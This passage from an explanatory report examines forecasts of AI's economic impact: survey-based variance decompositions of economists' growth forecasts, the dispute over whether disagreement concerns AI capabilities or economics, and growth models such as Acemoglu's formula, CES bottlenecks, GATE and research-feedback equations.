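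In AI models, pooling is more likely to hide disagreement, because drawing each parameter separately would break up the optimists' combination of high capability, wide adoption and large gains. Doing so could remove up to about two thirds of the variance in the productivity formula.

The remedy is to draw one expert at random for each run and use all of that expert's answers. The inputs are then correlated, so Shapley effects are better than Sobol indices for dividing the variance. The drawback is that this excludes any expert who skips a question.

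### Asking the public for model inputs

Korinek and colleagues took this approach with their survey of 10,980 American adults. Karger and colleagues had asked people to forecast outcomes such as GDP growth. Korinek and colleagues instead asked five questions about things that people may have seen for themselves or can easily picture. Three of the questions supply the inputs to the productivity formula:

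- **Share of tasks:** When will AI be able to do each of eight jobs as well as a skilled professional? The jobs range from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Each one that a person expects by 2030 adds about 0.07 to the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects.
- **Adoption:** Of the tasks AI can do, what share will people regularly use it for at work in 2030? An answer of "25–49 percent" becomes 0.37.
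- **Gain per use:** How long does a suitable task take with AI, compared with doing it without? "About half the time" becomes $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

Someone who expects seven of the eight jobs by 2030 and gives the two answers quoted above has inputs of 0.52, 0.37 and 0.69. The formula turns these into a gain of about 8 percent.

The 3,259 complete sets of answers exclude people who answered "not sure" to some items or received a version of the survey about 2027. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.20 to 0.59 for the share of tasks, 0.22 to 0.61 for adoption, and 0.09 to 1.02 for the gain per use. If every value in those ranges is equally likely and the inputs are independent, the gain per use by itself accounts for 54 percent of the variance. With the ranges from the three scenarios, it accounted for 30 percent, and adoption accounted for the most. The formula is the same, so the new ranking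 comes entirely from the public's wide disagreement about how much time AI saves.

Some of that disagreement may come from the wording. The question about time savings refers to today's AI, but Korinek and colleagues use the answer as the gain in 2030. A person who finds current AI useless and expects it to improve greatly would still get a gain of zero. (About 30 percent of respondents said that AI saves no time even on a task that suits it.)

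Estimates of the share of tasks also depend on how the question is asked. Among people in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, the median answer to the question about the eight jobs implied that AI will be able to do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. When Korinek and colleagues asked about respondents' own working hours, the median was 27 percent. With the survey's median values for adoption and gain per use, the 71 percent figure gives a productivity gain of about 4.6 percent, and the 27 percent figure gives about 1.8 percent.

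Other inputs are too technical for a public survey. One is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one task's output can replace another's. If it is low, the tasks that AI can't do hold back growth. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5, though published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Another is the returns to research, which they took from earlier work. With their values, permanently doubling research effort would eventually raise total factor productivity by about 16 percent. Every simulated respondent has the same values for these two inputs, so neither adds to the spread of the survey's results.

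### How far can one trust the answers?

Korinek and colleagues told respondents that finding a new job normally takes about three months, then asked how long it would take after losing one to AI. The median answer works out at about eight months, so respondents did not simply repeat the three-month figure, but it may still have acted as an anchor, pulling their answers towards it. Leaving the figure out could have been worse, because respondents who didn't know it would each have started from their own guess. Researchers could measure the effect by giving different starting figures to random halves of a pilot sample.

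Other experts' answers can be anchors too. The Delphi method aims to move experts towards consensus by showing them one another's estimates and reasons, then letting them revise their own. This can correct misunderstandings, but it can also lead experts to follow the most confident member. The classical model combines the answers mathematically, so the experts don't need to agree.

Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which makes an input look less important than it is. Analysts can use calibration questions to identify these experts and give the most overconfident ones less weight. Without such questions, analysts can at least widen the ranges and check whether the ranking of the inputs changes.

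The choice of experts can also affect the result. Drupp and colleagues invited 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They acknowledge that this rule lets in co-authors who know little about discounting and probably underrepresents economists from developing countries. Europeans were also more likely to reply, and they recommended a mean discount rate of 1.91 percent, compared with 2.60 percent for everyone else. Weighting Europeans by their share of the invitations would raise the overall mean only from 2.27 to about 2.35 percent, but reweighting cannot correct for the views of people who were never invited.

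A deeper objection is that economists have no special authority on what people today owe future generations. Drupp and colleagues reply that specialists have at least spent more time on the question than most people, and that governments already rely on their advice. Twenty-nine philosophers who work on discounting have since answered the same questions. Their median values for $\rho$ and $\eta$ lead to almost the same climate policy in DICE as the economists' medians, although the two groups' reasons are very different.

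An exact number can make a guess look like a measurement. An adoption rate of 0.37 in the survey data means only that a respondent ticked a box marked "25–49 percent". But words such as "widespread adoption" are no more accurate, and they make disagreements harder to notice. The analyst can run the model with several plausible curves and ranges, and report only the conclusions that hold for all of them. Screening the model with deliberately wide ranges first also helps, because the experts can then spend their time on the few inputs that could change the result.

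## Do forecasters disagree about AI capabilities or about economics?

Most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percent a year to economic growth, while most AI insiders expect between 3 and 30 percent. Cunningham (2025) makes this comparison in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* and attributes the gap mainly to different expectations about how fast AI will improve. He writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". His "economics" includes AI's present effect on the economy, how quickly people adopt it, and how well its services can replace human ones. If he is right, an economist who became convinced that AI will soon do most human work would make a growth forecast similar to an insider's, and better evidence about AI progress would bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

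Some of the published estimates fit this account. Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 points a year assumes that AI can affect 20 percent of tasks, a share taken from a study of what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could do. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe, also in Cunningham's collection, uses nearly the same share, 19.9 percent. The two highest estimates come from models in which machines eventually take over all or nearly all tasks. Much of the gap between the highest and lowest estimates is therefore due to some forecasts assuming weak AI and others assuming very strong AI.

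The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues also seem to support him, because they use the same equations with different assumptions about AI, and the results range from slightly faster growth to growth of 15 percent a year. But one of those assumptions is adoption, which Cunningham counts as economics, and it accounts for 37 percent of the logarithmic gap between the modest and extreme productivity gains. Cunningham also notes that forecasting markets predict large advances in AI but small economic effects, which is hard to explain if the dispute is only about capabilities.

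### Asking for forecasts under three scenarios

A more direct test is to ask people what they would expect if AI reached a given level of capability. Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026. They invited 4,866 experts, and 147 of them completed a survey that took eight hours on average. After checking qualifications, they kept 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public.

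Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and just two came from the list of well-known economists. The team reweighted the economists by experience and region, and the main results changed little. But we can't tell from reweighting whether people willing to spend a working day forecasting AI think differently from those who declined.

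The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, laboratories run by AI make rapid advances in solar cells, and taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could.
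- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

The team told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, and that regulation or social norms might delay its use. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent probability, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

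The growth forecasts differ much less between scenarios than the scenario descriptions might suggest. For 2025 to 2029, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.0 percent a year in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. For 2045 to 2049, the median economist still expected 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and only slightly more than before, 3.5 percent, in the rapid one. The AI experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario were 3.7 percent for the earlier period and 5.3 percent for the later one.

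Karger and colleagues report that economists' written reasons most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. Many also pointed to trade wars, an ageing population, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

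### Splitting the variance four ways

To measure disagreement, the team needed a whole distribution from each person. Respondents gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for growth overall and for growth in the rapid scenario. The team fitted a normal curve to each set of three. (For outcomes with an upper and a lower limit, such as the share of adults in the labour force, it used a beta distribution, which stays within them.)

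For the slow and moderate scenarios they gave only the 50th percentile, so the team merged these two and worked out the mean and variance that each forecaster's other answers implied. Someone who expects growth of 2.5 percent overall and 3.3 percent under rapid AI, and gives rapid AI a 14 percent chance, must expect

$$\frac{2.5-0.14\times3.3}{0.86}=2.4\%$$

if rapid AI doesn't arrive. The variance follows in a similar way.

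The team then pooled the forecasters and applied the law of total variance twice, first to the scenarios and then to the forecasters. Let $R$ be 1 if AI progress is rapid and 0 if it isn't, and let $F$ be a forecaster picked at random. The variance of growth, $Y$, is the sum of four terms:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid R,F)]}_{\text{uncertainty within scenarios}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R,F]\mid R)]}_{\text{disagreement within scenarios}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R]\mid F)]}_{\text{uncertainty between scenarios}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid R]\mid F])}_{\text{disagreement between scenarios}}$$

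The first term measures how unsure each forecaster would still be about growth after learning which scenario had come true. The second measures how far the forecasters' central estimates differ within the same scenario. The third reflects each forecaster's doubt about which scenario will happen, and the fourth how much forecasters differ in the odds they give each scenario. Karger and colleagues treat the second term as disagreement about economics and the fourth as disagreement about capabilities.

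For economists the four terms have these shares of the total variance, in percent:

| | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | 78.7 | 75.3 | 85.2 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 16.1 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| Uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

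Most of the variance in 2030 growth is uncertainty, which has no bearing on what the economists disagree about. Disagreement makes up 16.4 percent of the variance, and 16.1 of those percentage points are within scenarios. On this measure, about 98 percent of the economists' disagreement is about economics, and the team concludes that Cunningham was wrong. The pattern was the same for the AI experts, the superforecasters and the public.

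Nearly all of the between-scenario share reflects economists' uncertainty about how fast AI will progress, rather than disagreement among them. An economist who gives rapid AI a 14 percent chance is unsure whether it will come, and would be just as unsure if every other economist gave the same odds. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary of the study that puts this share at 5.2 percent and mistakenly attributes it to disagreement about AI capabilities.

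The split between uncertainty and disagreement can change substantially over a longer period. For the labour force participation rate (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), the variance due to uncertainty within scenarios roughly doubles between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts, while the variance due to disagreement grows about tenfold. The economists' central forecasts for 2050 have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points within a scenario. Among the AI experts, disagreement within scenarios makes up 62 percent of the variance.

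### What if rapid AI added ten points of growth?

The size of the capability terms depends on how much growth people expect rapid AI to add. Let $G$ be the gap between the pooled growth forecasts with and without rapid AI, and $p$ the probability that a forecaster gives to rapid AI. The last two terms in the decomposition then simplify to

$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\,G^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{Var}(p)\,G^2,$$

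and their sum is $\bar p(1-\bar p)G^2$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability. If $G$ were zero, both would be zero, however bitterly the forecasters disagreed about AI.

The published figures are enough to recover $G$. The standard deviation of the economists' 2030 growth forecasts is 1.494 points, so the variance is 2.23, and 5.1 percent of that is 0.114. With an average probability of 14 percent,

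$$0.14\times0.86\times G^2\approx0.114,$$

which gives a gap of about 0.97 points. The panel expects rapid AI to add only about one point to growth, so different odds of rapid AI can hardly affect its forecasts. The middle half of the economists gave odds between 6.7 and 20 percent. Moving from the bottom to the top of that range raises expected growth by 0.13 points. The middle half of their forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario, by contrast, ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

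Suppose instead that the panel expected rapid AI to add ten points, but gave the same odds and had the same uncertainty and disagreement within each scenario. The shares would be very different:

| | Actual panel, gap of about 1 point | Hypothetical panel, gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | 78.7% | 12% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 16.1% | 2.5% |
| Uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% | 80% |
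| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% | 5% |

In the second panel, disagreement about capabilities is twice as large as disagreement about economics, although nobody's views on AI progress have changed. The two disagreements are equal when the gap is about seven points.

Karger and colleagues' worked example gives a similar result. Forecaster A gives rapid AI a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent with it and 2 percent without it. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with it and 2.4 percent without it. The pooled forecasts of growth with and without rapid AI differ by 5.4 percentage points. Disagreement about the probability of rapid AI accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for 3 percent, so these two forecasters disagree mainly about capabilities.

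The ten-point result, however, assumes that forecasters' central estimates of growth in the rapid scenario would still have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, as the actual economists' estimates do. People who expected ten extra points on average would probably differ by more than that. If the standard deviation exceeded about 1.8 points, disagreement about economics would again be larger than disagreement about capabilities. Cunningham's conclusion therefore requires forecasters who expect very large effects from advanced AI and broadly agree on their size.

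The team's method made such a result hard to find. The team capped growth forecasts at 10 percent so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance, but some experts had forecast much higher growth. Since growth without rapid AI is about 2.4 percent, the cap keeps the gap between growth with and without rapid AI below about 7.6 points. Even if every economist had forecast 30 percent growth under rapid AI, the capped gap would barely have passed the level at which the two kinds of disagreement are equal.

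Timing may also have kept the gap small. The 2030 growth figure is an average for 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, so much of the measured growth comes before the technology. The 2050 forecasts don't have this problem, and the same calculation for them gives a gap of about 1.4 points, with nearly the same shares as for 2030. Most of these economists evidently expect a small effect even after AI has had two decades to spread.

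### Does "within scenarios" mean economics?

Economists can disagree about growth within a scenario for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their views on immigration or trade policy. Disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16.1 percent of the variance in 2030 growth forecasts, and 10.5 of those 16.1 points come from the merged slow and moderate scenario. For labour force participation in 2050, that scenario contributes 32.2 of 39.7 points. Most of the within-scenario disagreement that Karger and colleagues measured is therefore about the economy in a world where AI progress isn't rapid, although they summarise their finding as disagreement over the economic effects of highly capable AI.

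Subtracting each person's slow-scenario forecast from their rapid-scenario forecast would mostly cancel out their views about ageing or trade. The team collected both forecasts but did not base the decomposition on the difference. The ranking of the two kinds of disagreement would probably stay the same, because the 5.6 points from the rapid scenario alone far exceed the 0.3 percent from different odds.

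The "within scenarios" terms also contain some disagreement about AI. Economists differ much more about the probability of the slow scenario than about that of the rapid one. The middle half put the slow scenario's probability between 17 and 60 percent. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios counts this disagreement as economic. The probabilities have a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points, and the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are 0.6 points apart, so the disagreement contributes only about $0.3^2\times0.6^2=0.03$ to a variance of 2.23, or 1.5 percent.

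Karger and colleagues acknowledge two related problems. Each scenario combines several abilities, so one respondent may have imagined good software and poor robots while another imagined that both worked well. The categories are also broad, so one person who expects rapid progress may have in mind AI that barely qualifies, while another expects AI far beyond that. Any difference between their growth forecasts is still counted as disagreement about economics. The team thinks the effect is limited because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

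That answer is fairly convincing for the first problem but less so for the second. The rapid scenario is the top category, so it covers everything from AI that outperforms most workers to AI that outperforms all of humanity at everything. Few of the surveyed economists may have had the stronger version in mind, but many insiders would, and for them a single category would hide much of the disagreement Cunningham describes.

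Some answers were also inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI a 50 percent chance, and their growth forecast has a standard deviation of 3 points if rapid AI comes but only 2 points overall. The rapid scenario alone then contributes $0.5\times9=4.5$ to the variance, more than the overall variance of 4, so the variance in the other scenarios would have to be negative. The team left out between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because they failed this consistency test. It notes that either the beliefs or the fitted curves could be at fault. The test is harder to pass for people who give rapid AI a high probability, so leaving these answers out may have removed some of the disagreement about capabilities.

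The survey may also have anchored its respondents by displaying historical data prominently beside each question. Karger and colleagues suggest this as one reason the growth forecasts are lower than those of some people in the industry. A chart of US growth since 1980, mostly between 1 and 5 percent, gives respondents no example of 15 percent growth. Anchoring on this chart would lower forecasts for the rapid scenario more than for the slow one, which would shrink the gap on which the capability terms depend.

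### Economists, insiders and model builders

The conditional forecasts are better evidence against Cunningham than the variance shares are. If economists and insiders disagreed only about AI progress, economists who assumed rapid progress should forecast growth like insiders, but they don't. Compared with the slow scenario, rapid AI adds 1.3 points to the median economist's growth forecast for the late 2020s and 1.5 points for the late 2040s. That takes the typical economist in the survey only to the top of Cunningham's range for economists, below the range for insiders, which starts at 3.

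Cunningham's argument could still hold if insiders expect something much stronger than the rapid scenario, or if the historical charts led the economists to give lower answers. Either could explain part of the difference, but the rapid scenario's AI, which surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks at no greater cost, is already most of what insiders predict. Cunningham appears not to have published a reply.

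His argument works better for people who build growth models. Karger and colleagues accept that Acemoglu's scepticism and the optimism of economists such as Korinek are partly compatible, because both sides use similar mechanisms and apply them to different levels of AI capability and adoption. Acemoglu has AI taking over about 5 percent of tasks in ten years, while Korinek and Suh's 18 percent assumes full automation. (The agreement has limits. AI Frontiers traces the difference between Goldman Sachs's forecast and that of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD, to how well institutions can absorb AI that both expect to be useful.)

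Model builders and survey respondents were answering different questions. A model builder works out what follows if AI can do certain tasks, and can leave out wars, regulators and power shortages. The surveyed economists were forecasting actual US growth, so they took all of those into account. Cunningham may therefore be right that the published models differ mainly in their assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues are right that the economists they surveyed disagree mainly about AI's effect on the economy.

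Which term is larger also depends on who is on the panel. The economists' odds of rapid AI have a standard deviation of only about 8 points, and the surveyed AI experts' odds were not much more spread out. Suppose a new panel were half economists who give rapid AI a 10 percent chance and half insiders who give it 80 percent. The standard deviation would be 35 points. If disagreement within scenarios stayed the same, the capability term would exceed it once the gap passed 1.7 points, compared with 7 for the original panel. In practice, the two halves would also disagree about how rapid AI affects growth, so both terms would rise.

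A later survey illustrates how little the probability of rapid AI affects the growth forecasts of people who expect it to have a small effect. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid AI a 20 percent chance, twice the 10 percent in the original sample, but the median forecast for overall growth to 2030 was 2.5 percent in both. The comparison is loose because the samples contained different people, but the result is consistent with economists expecting rapid AI to add one percentage point to growth. In that case, raising its probability by ten points adds only 0.1 points to expected growth. For someone who thinks rapid AI would add ten points, the same change in probability adds a full point.

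## Which assumptions separate the models of AI and economic growth?

Growth modelers write down their assumptions, so it is easier to find out why two models disagree than why two survey respondents do. In the simplest case, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, got a different ten-year productivity estimate than Acemoglu did because they put different numbers into his formula.

The formula starts with the share of the economy's tasks that are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or speed them up. It multiplies this by the share of exposed tasks for which using AI would pay, the saving in labour costs on those tasks, and labour's share of the cost of doing them:

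- Acemoglu: 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.70 percent
- Aghion and Bunel: 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8 percent

These come to 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points a year over ten years. The table starts from Acemoglu's values and replaces them one at a time with Aghion and Bunel's. The last column uses logarithms to divide the gap between the two estimates, so the order of the replacements doesn't matter.

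| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 0.199 | 0.60 | 2.1% | 49% |
| Share for which AI pays | 0.23 | 0.50 | 1.5% | 34% |
| Labour cost saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.0% | 17% |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.7% | 0% |

Nearly half of the gap comes from how researchers measure exposure. Acemoglu's 19.9 percent is from a study that rated individual tasks, and another such study found 18.5 percent for rich countries. Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent is from a study that rated the abilities a job requires. News about AI progress would not by itself show which method is better.

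The second input, 23 percent, is easier to judge. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI would be cost-effective for that share of suitable tasks at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel point out that computing costs had been falling by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, the same study estimates that the share would reach about 50 percent after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent. For the third input, Acemoglu averaged two experiments. He left out another, in which programmers were 56 percent more productive with AI, because its task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it.

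They also estimated the gain without the formula. If AI raises productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3 percentage points a year, and if it matches computers in the United States around 2000, it will add 0.8. Both figures are above the 0.68 they got from the formula, but this method assumes that AI resembles one of those technologies, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

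### How a few unautomated tasks can cap output

Acemoglu's formula has no term for how well the output of one task can replace that of another. It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving on a task raises total productivity by the saving times the task's share of spending, regardless of how well tasks substitute for each other. When savings are large, the productivity gain depends heavily on that substitution.

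Economists measure how easily one task's output can replace another's with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If one task's output becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another's, the economy uses about $\sigma$ percent more of it relative to the other. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the tasks are complements, like cooking a meal and serving it, and spending shifts towards the scarcer one. When $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes, and spending shifts towards the one that has become cheaper.

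Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and produces one unit of each. A CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function combines them into total output:

$$Y=\left[\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Total output starts at 1. AI then takes over nine of the ten tasks and multiplies the output of each, while people keep doing the tenth as before.

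| Elasticity | Nine tasks up 10% | Nine tasks × 10 | Nine tasks × 100 | Nine tasks unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 7.9 | 63 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.09 | 8.7 | 83 | no limit |

The elasticity makes almost no difference when the improvement is 10 percent, so leaving it out of a forecast of small effects does little harm, but it changes the answer by a factor of 30 when the improvement is a hundredfold. An elasticity of 0.5 makes the formula a harmonic mean, $10/\sum(1/y_i)$. Even if nine of the terms in the sum shrink to zero, the tenth limits output to 10. Once the other nine tasks have improved a hundredfold, the tenth takes 92 percent of spending, up from 10 percent.

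The cap also depends on what happens to the people who did the other nine tasks. If they all move to the tenth, its output rises from one unit to ten, and the cap rises from 10 to 100.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the unautomated tasks "weak links" and apply the same reasoning to the US economy. If a group of tasks accounts for a share $s$ of GDP and machines become infinitely productive at all of them, while nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of

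$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is 0.5 and by 1 percent if it is 0.3. If all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of GDP, were unlimited and free, GDP would rise by 50 percent with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and by just under 20 percent with $\sigma$ at 0.3.

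Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks can't be higher than that. They also cite business spending on computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if computing complements other inputs. This is good evidence about computers that did a limited range of tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that can take over the tasks that used to be the bottleneck.

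### GATE: from computing power to growth and back

GATE, Epoch AI's integrated assessment model, also treats tasks as complements, but its growth rates are far higher. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with four steps:

1. The economy invests in chips, data centres, and research on hardware and software. These produce effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
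2. Effective compute spent on training widens the range of tasks AI can do. Effective compute spent on running the trained systems determines how many "digital workers" do them.
3. Human and digital workers produce output together with ordinary capital.
4. Part of the extra output goes back into AI investment.

An imaginary planner with perfect foresight chooses how much to invest each year so as to maximise the present value of everyone's consumption.

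With its default settings, GATE produces world growth of 23 percent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of the model's developers, call this "far too aggressive to be plausible" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They were more interested in the model's result that growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it has automated between 50 and 70 percent.

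GATE's substitution parameter is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61. A low elasticity limits how much an economy can produce at a given level of automation, but growth can be very fast while that limit is rising. In the simple CES function, going from 10 to 30 percent of tasks automated raises the limit by 47 percent if displaced workers stay idle and by 89 percent if they all move to the remaining tasks. If that took three years, the combined output of all tasks could grow by 14 or 24 percent a year. (GDP would grow as fast only if capital kept up.)

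Potlogea and Ho also tested three additions that slow growth in the model. In one, AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so they do less of it. In another, investors think there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to automate more than 30 percent of tasks. In the third, displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it still becomes explosive near full automation. Tightening the bottlenecks between tasks usually doesn't prevent the acceleration either.

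In these tests, the share of tasks that AI has automated affects growth most, and the frictions affect it less. But the tests switch assumptions on in blocks, so they can't show how much of the variance comes from each parameter. A global analysis that calculated this would have to remove runs in which the program failed to find the best investment path, or it would count those failures as real effects of the parameters. Epoch AI warns in its guide to the model that such failures sometimes occur for certain parameter values, and advises users to check for them by changing the settings slightly and seeing whether the result jumps.

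Outside reviewers mostly criticised the parts of GATE that turn computing power into economic output. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), they object that there is no particular justification for the S-shaped curve from effective compute to automated tasks, or for the assumption that 10 percent of tasks are automated at the start. They also doubt that one elasticity can describe every pair of tasks when tasks range from trimming a hedge to driving a bus. The economist Ben Golub, whose generally admiring review Epoch AI published, thought the biggest gap was the fixed elasticity. AI that helps experienced staff today may supervise or replace them later, which could change the model's qualitative results. He also noted that GATE has no new tasks for displaced workers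 to take up.

Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism comes from both directions. Sceptics say the model leaves out slow adoption, robotics and market power, while some AI researchers say its forecasts are too cautious because it doesn't allow software to improve itself explosively without more hardware. Criticism from both directions doesn't mean the errors cancel out. The objection to the curve is the most serious because the curve determines how quickly AI automates tasks, and growth in the model depends mainly on that speed.

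GATE's investment figures are another reason for caution. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output, while OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was $500 billion over several years. Accounting for underpaid research and investor uncertainty lowers the model's figure only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the model and actual investment partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit they can't say what causes it. Because reinvestment drives the loop, an error in how GATE models it would carry over into the growth rates.

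### What three scenarios leave constant

Korinek and colleagues set the amount of AI directly instead of deriving it from investment. Their scenarios differ in how many tasks AI performs, how large the gains are and what happens to displaced workers.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that which AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
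| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, relative to no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because automation needs machines. When AI takes over a task, the work moves from labour to capital, which raises the return on capital, so people build more machines.

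All three scenarios set the elasticity of substitution to 0.5 and leave out robotics and runaway feedback from research. Because these assumptions don't vary, a sensitivity analysis of the scenario inputs would give each an index of zero, whether or not it affects the results.

The paper's closed-form solution can be used to test how much the elasticity matters. It leaves out unemployment, so at the paper's elasticity of 0.5 the extreme scenario raises GDP by 43 percent instead of 32. With the other inputs unchanged, an elasticity of 0.3 gives 42 percent and one of 0.9 gives 48 percent. The choice makes little difference up to 2030 because even in the extreme scenario AI does only 30 percent of the work and slightly more than doubles productivity on it. That scenario is much closer to the second column of the CES table than to the last.

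Another constant, the elasticity of capital supply, matters more. It is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rent on it rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3 in every scenario, half the value they infer from earlier research, because capital takes time to build. They also test other values separately. In the closed-form solution, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 29 percent if the elasticity is 1, 50 percent if it is 6, and 58 percent if capital is available without limit at the current rent. How fast companies can build data centres and power plants could therefore change the 2030 result more than any plausible value for substitution between tasks.

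*Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about substitution using a model of the Australian economy, in which generative AI raises GDP by 29.8 percent after roughly two decades. Changing the conventional substitution elasticities has a modest effect on this result, which depends much more on how unevenly AI's gains are spread across tasks. When a few tasks have extremely large gains (a "fat tail"), the effect on GDP is about twice as large as when the gains are more even. Acemoglu's formula and the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues both use an average gain per task, so neither can show this effect.

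### Can research sustain the acceleration?

If AI also does research, better AI can produce still better AI. Whether this speeds up growth for long depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Many growth models use an equation of the form

$$\dot A = \nu R^{\lambda}A^{\phi},$$

where $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot A$ is how fast it grows, $R$ is research effort and $\nu$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and $\phi$ is below 1 if each proportional improvement takes more effort than the last. A permanent increase in research effort then eventually raises the stock of ideas in proportion to $R^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma=\lambda/(1-\phi)$.

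Korinek and colleagues use a $\gamma$ of about 0.35, taken from historical data. Doubling research effort would then eventually multiply the stock of ideas by $2^{0.35}$, or 1.27. If AI made research effort grow in proportion to ideas, effort would also rise by 27 percent, which would multiply ideas by another 1.09. The next round would add about 3 percent, and the process would die out with ideas 45 percent above where they started. Growth would keep speeding up only if $\gamma$ were above 1. With a $\gamma$ of 1.2, for example, successive rounds would multiply ideas by 2.3, 2.7 and 3.3.

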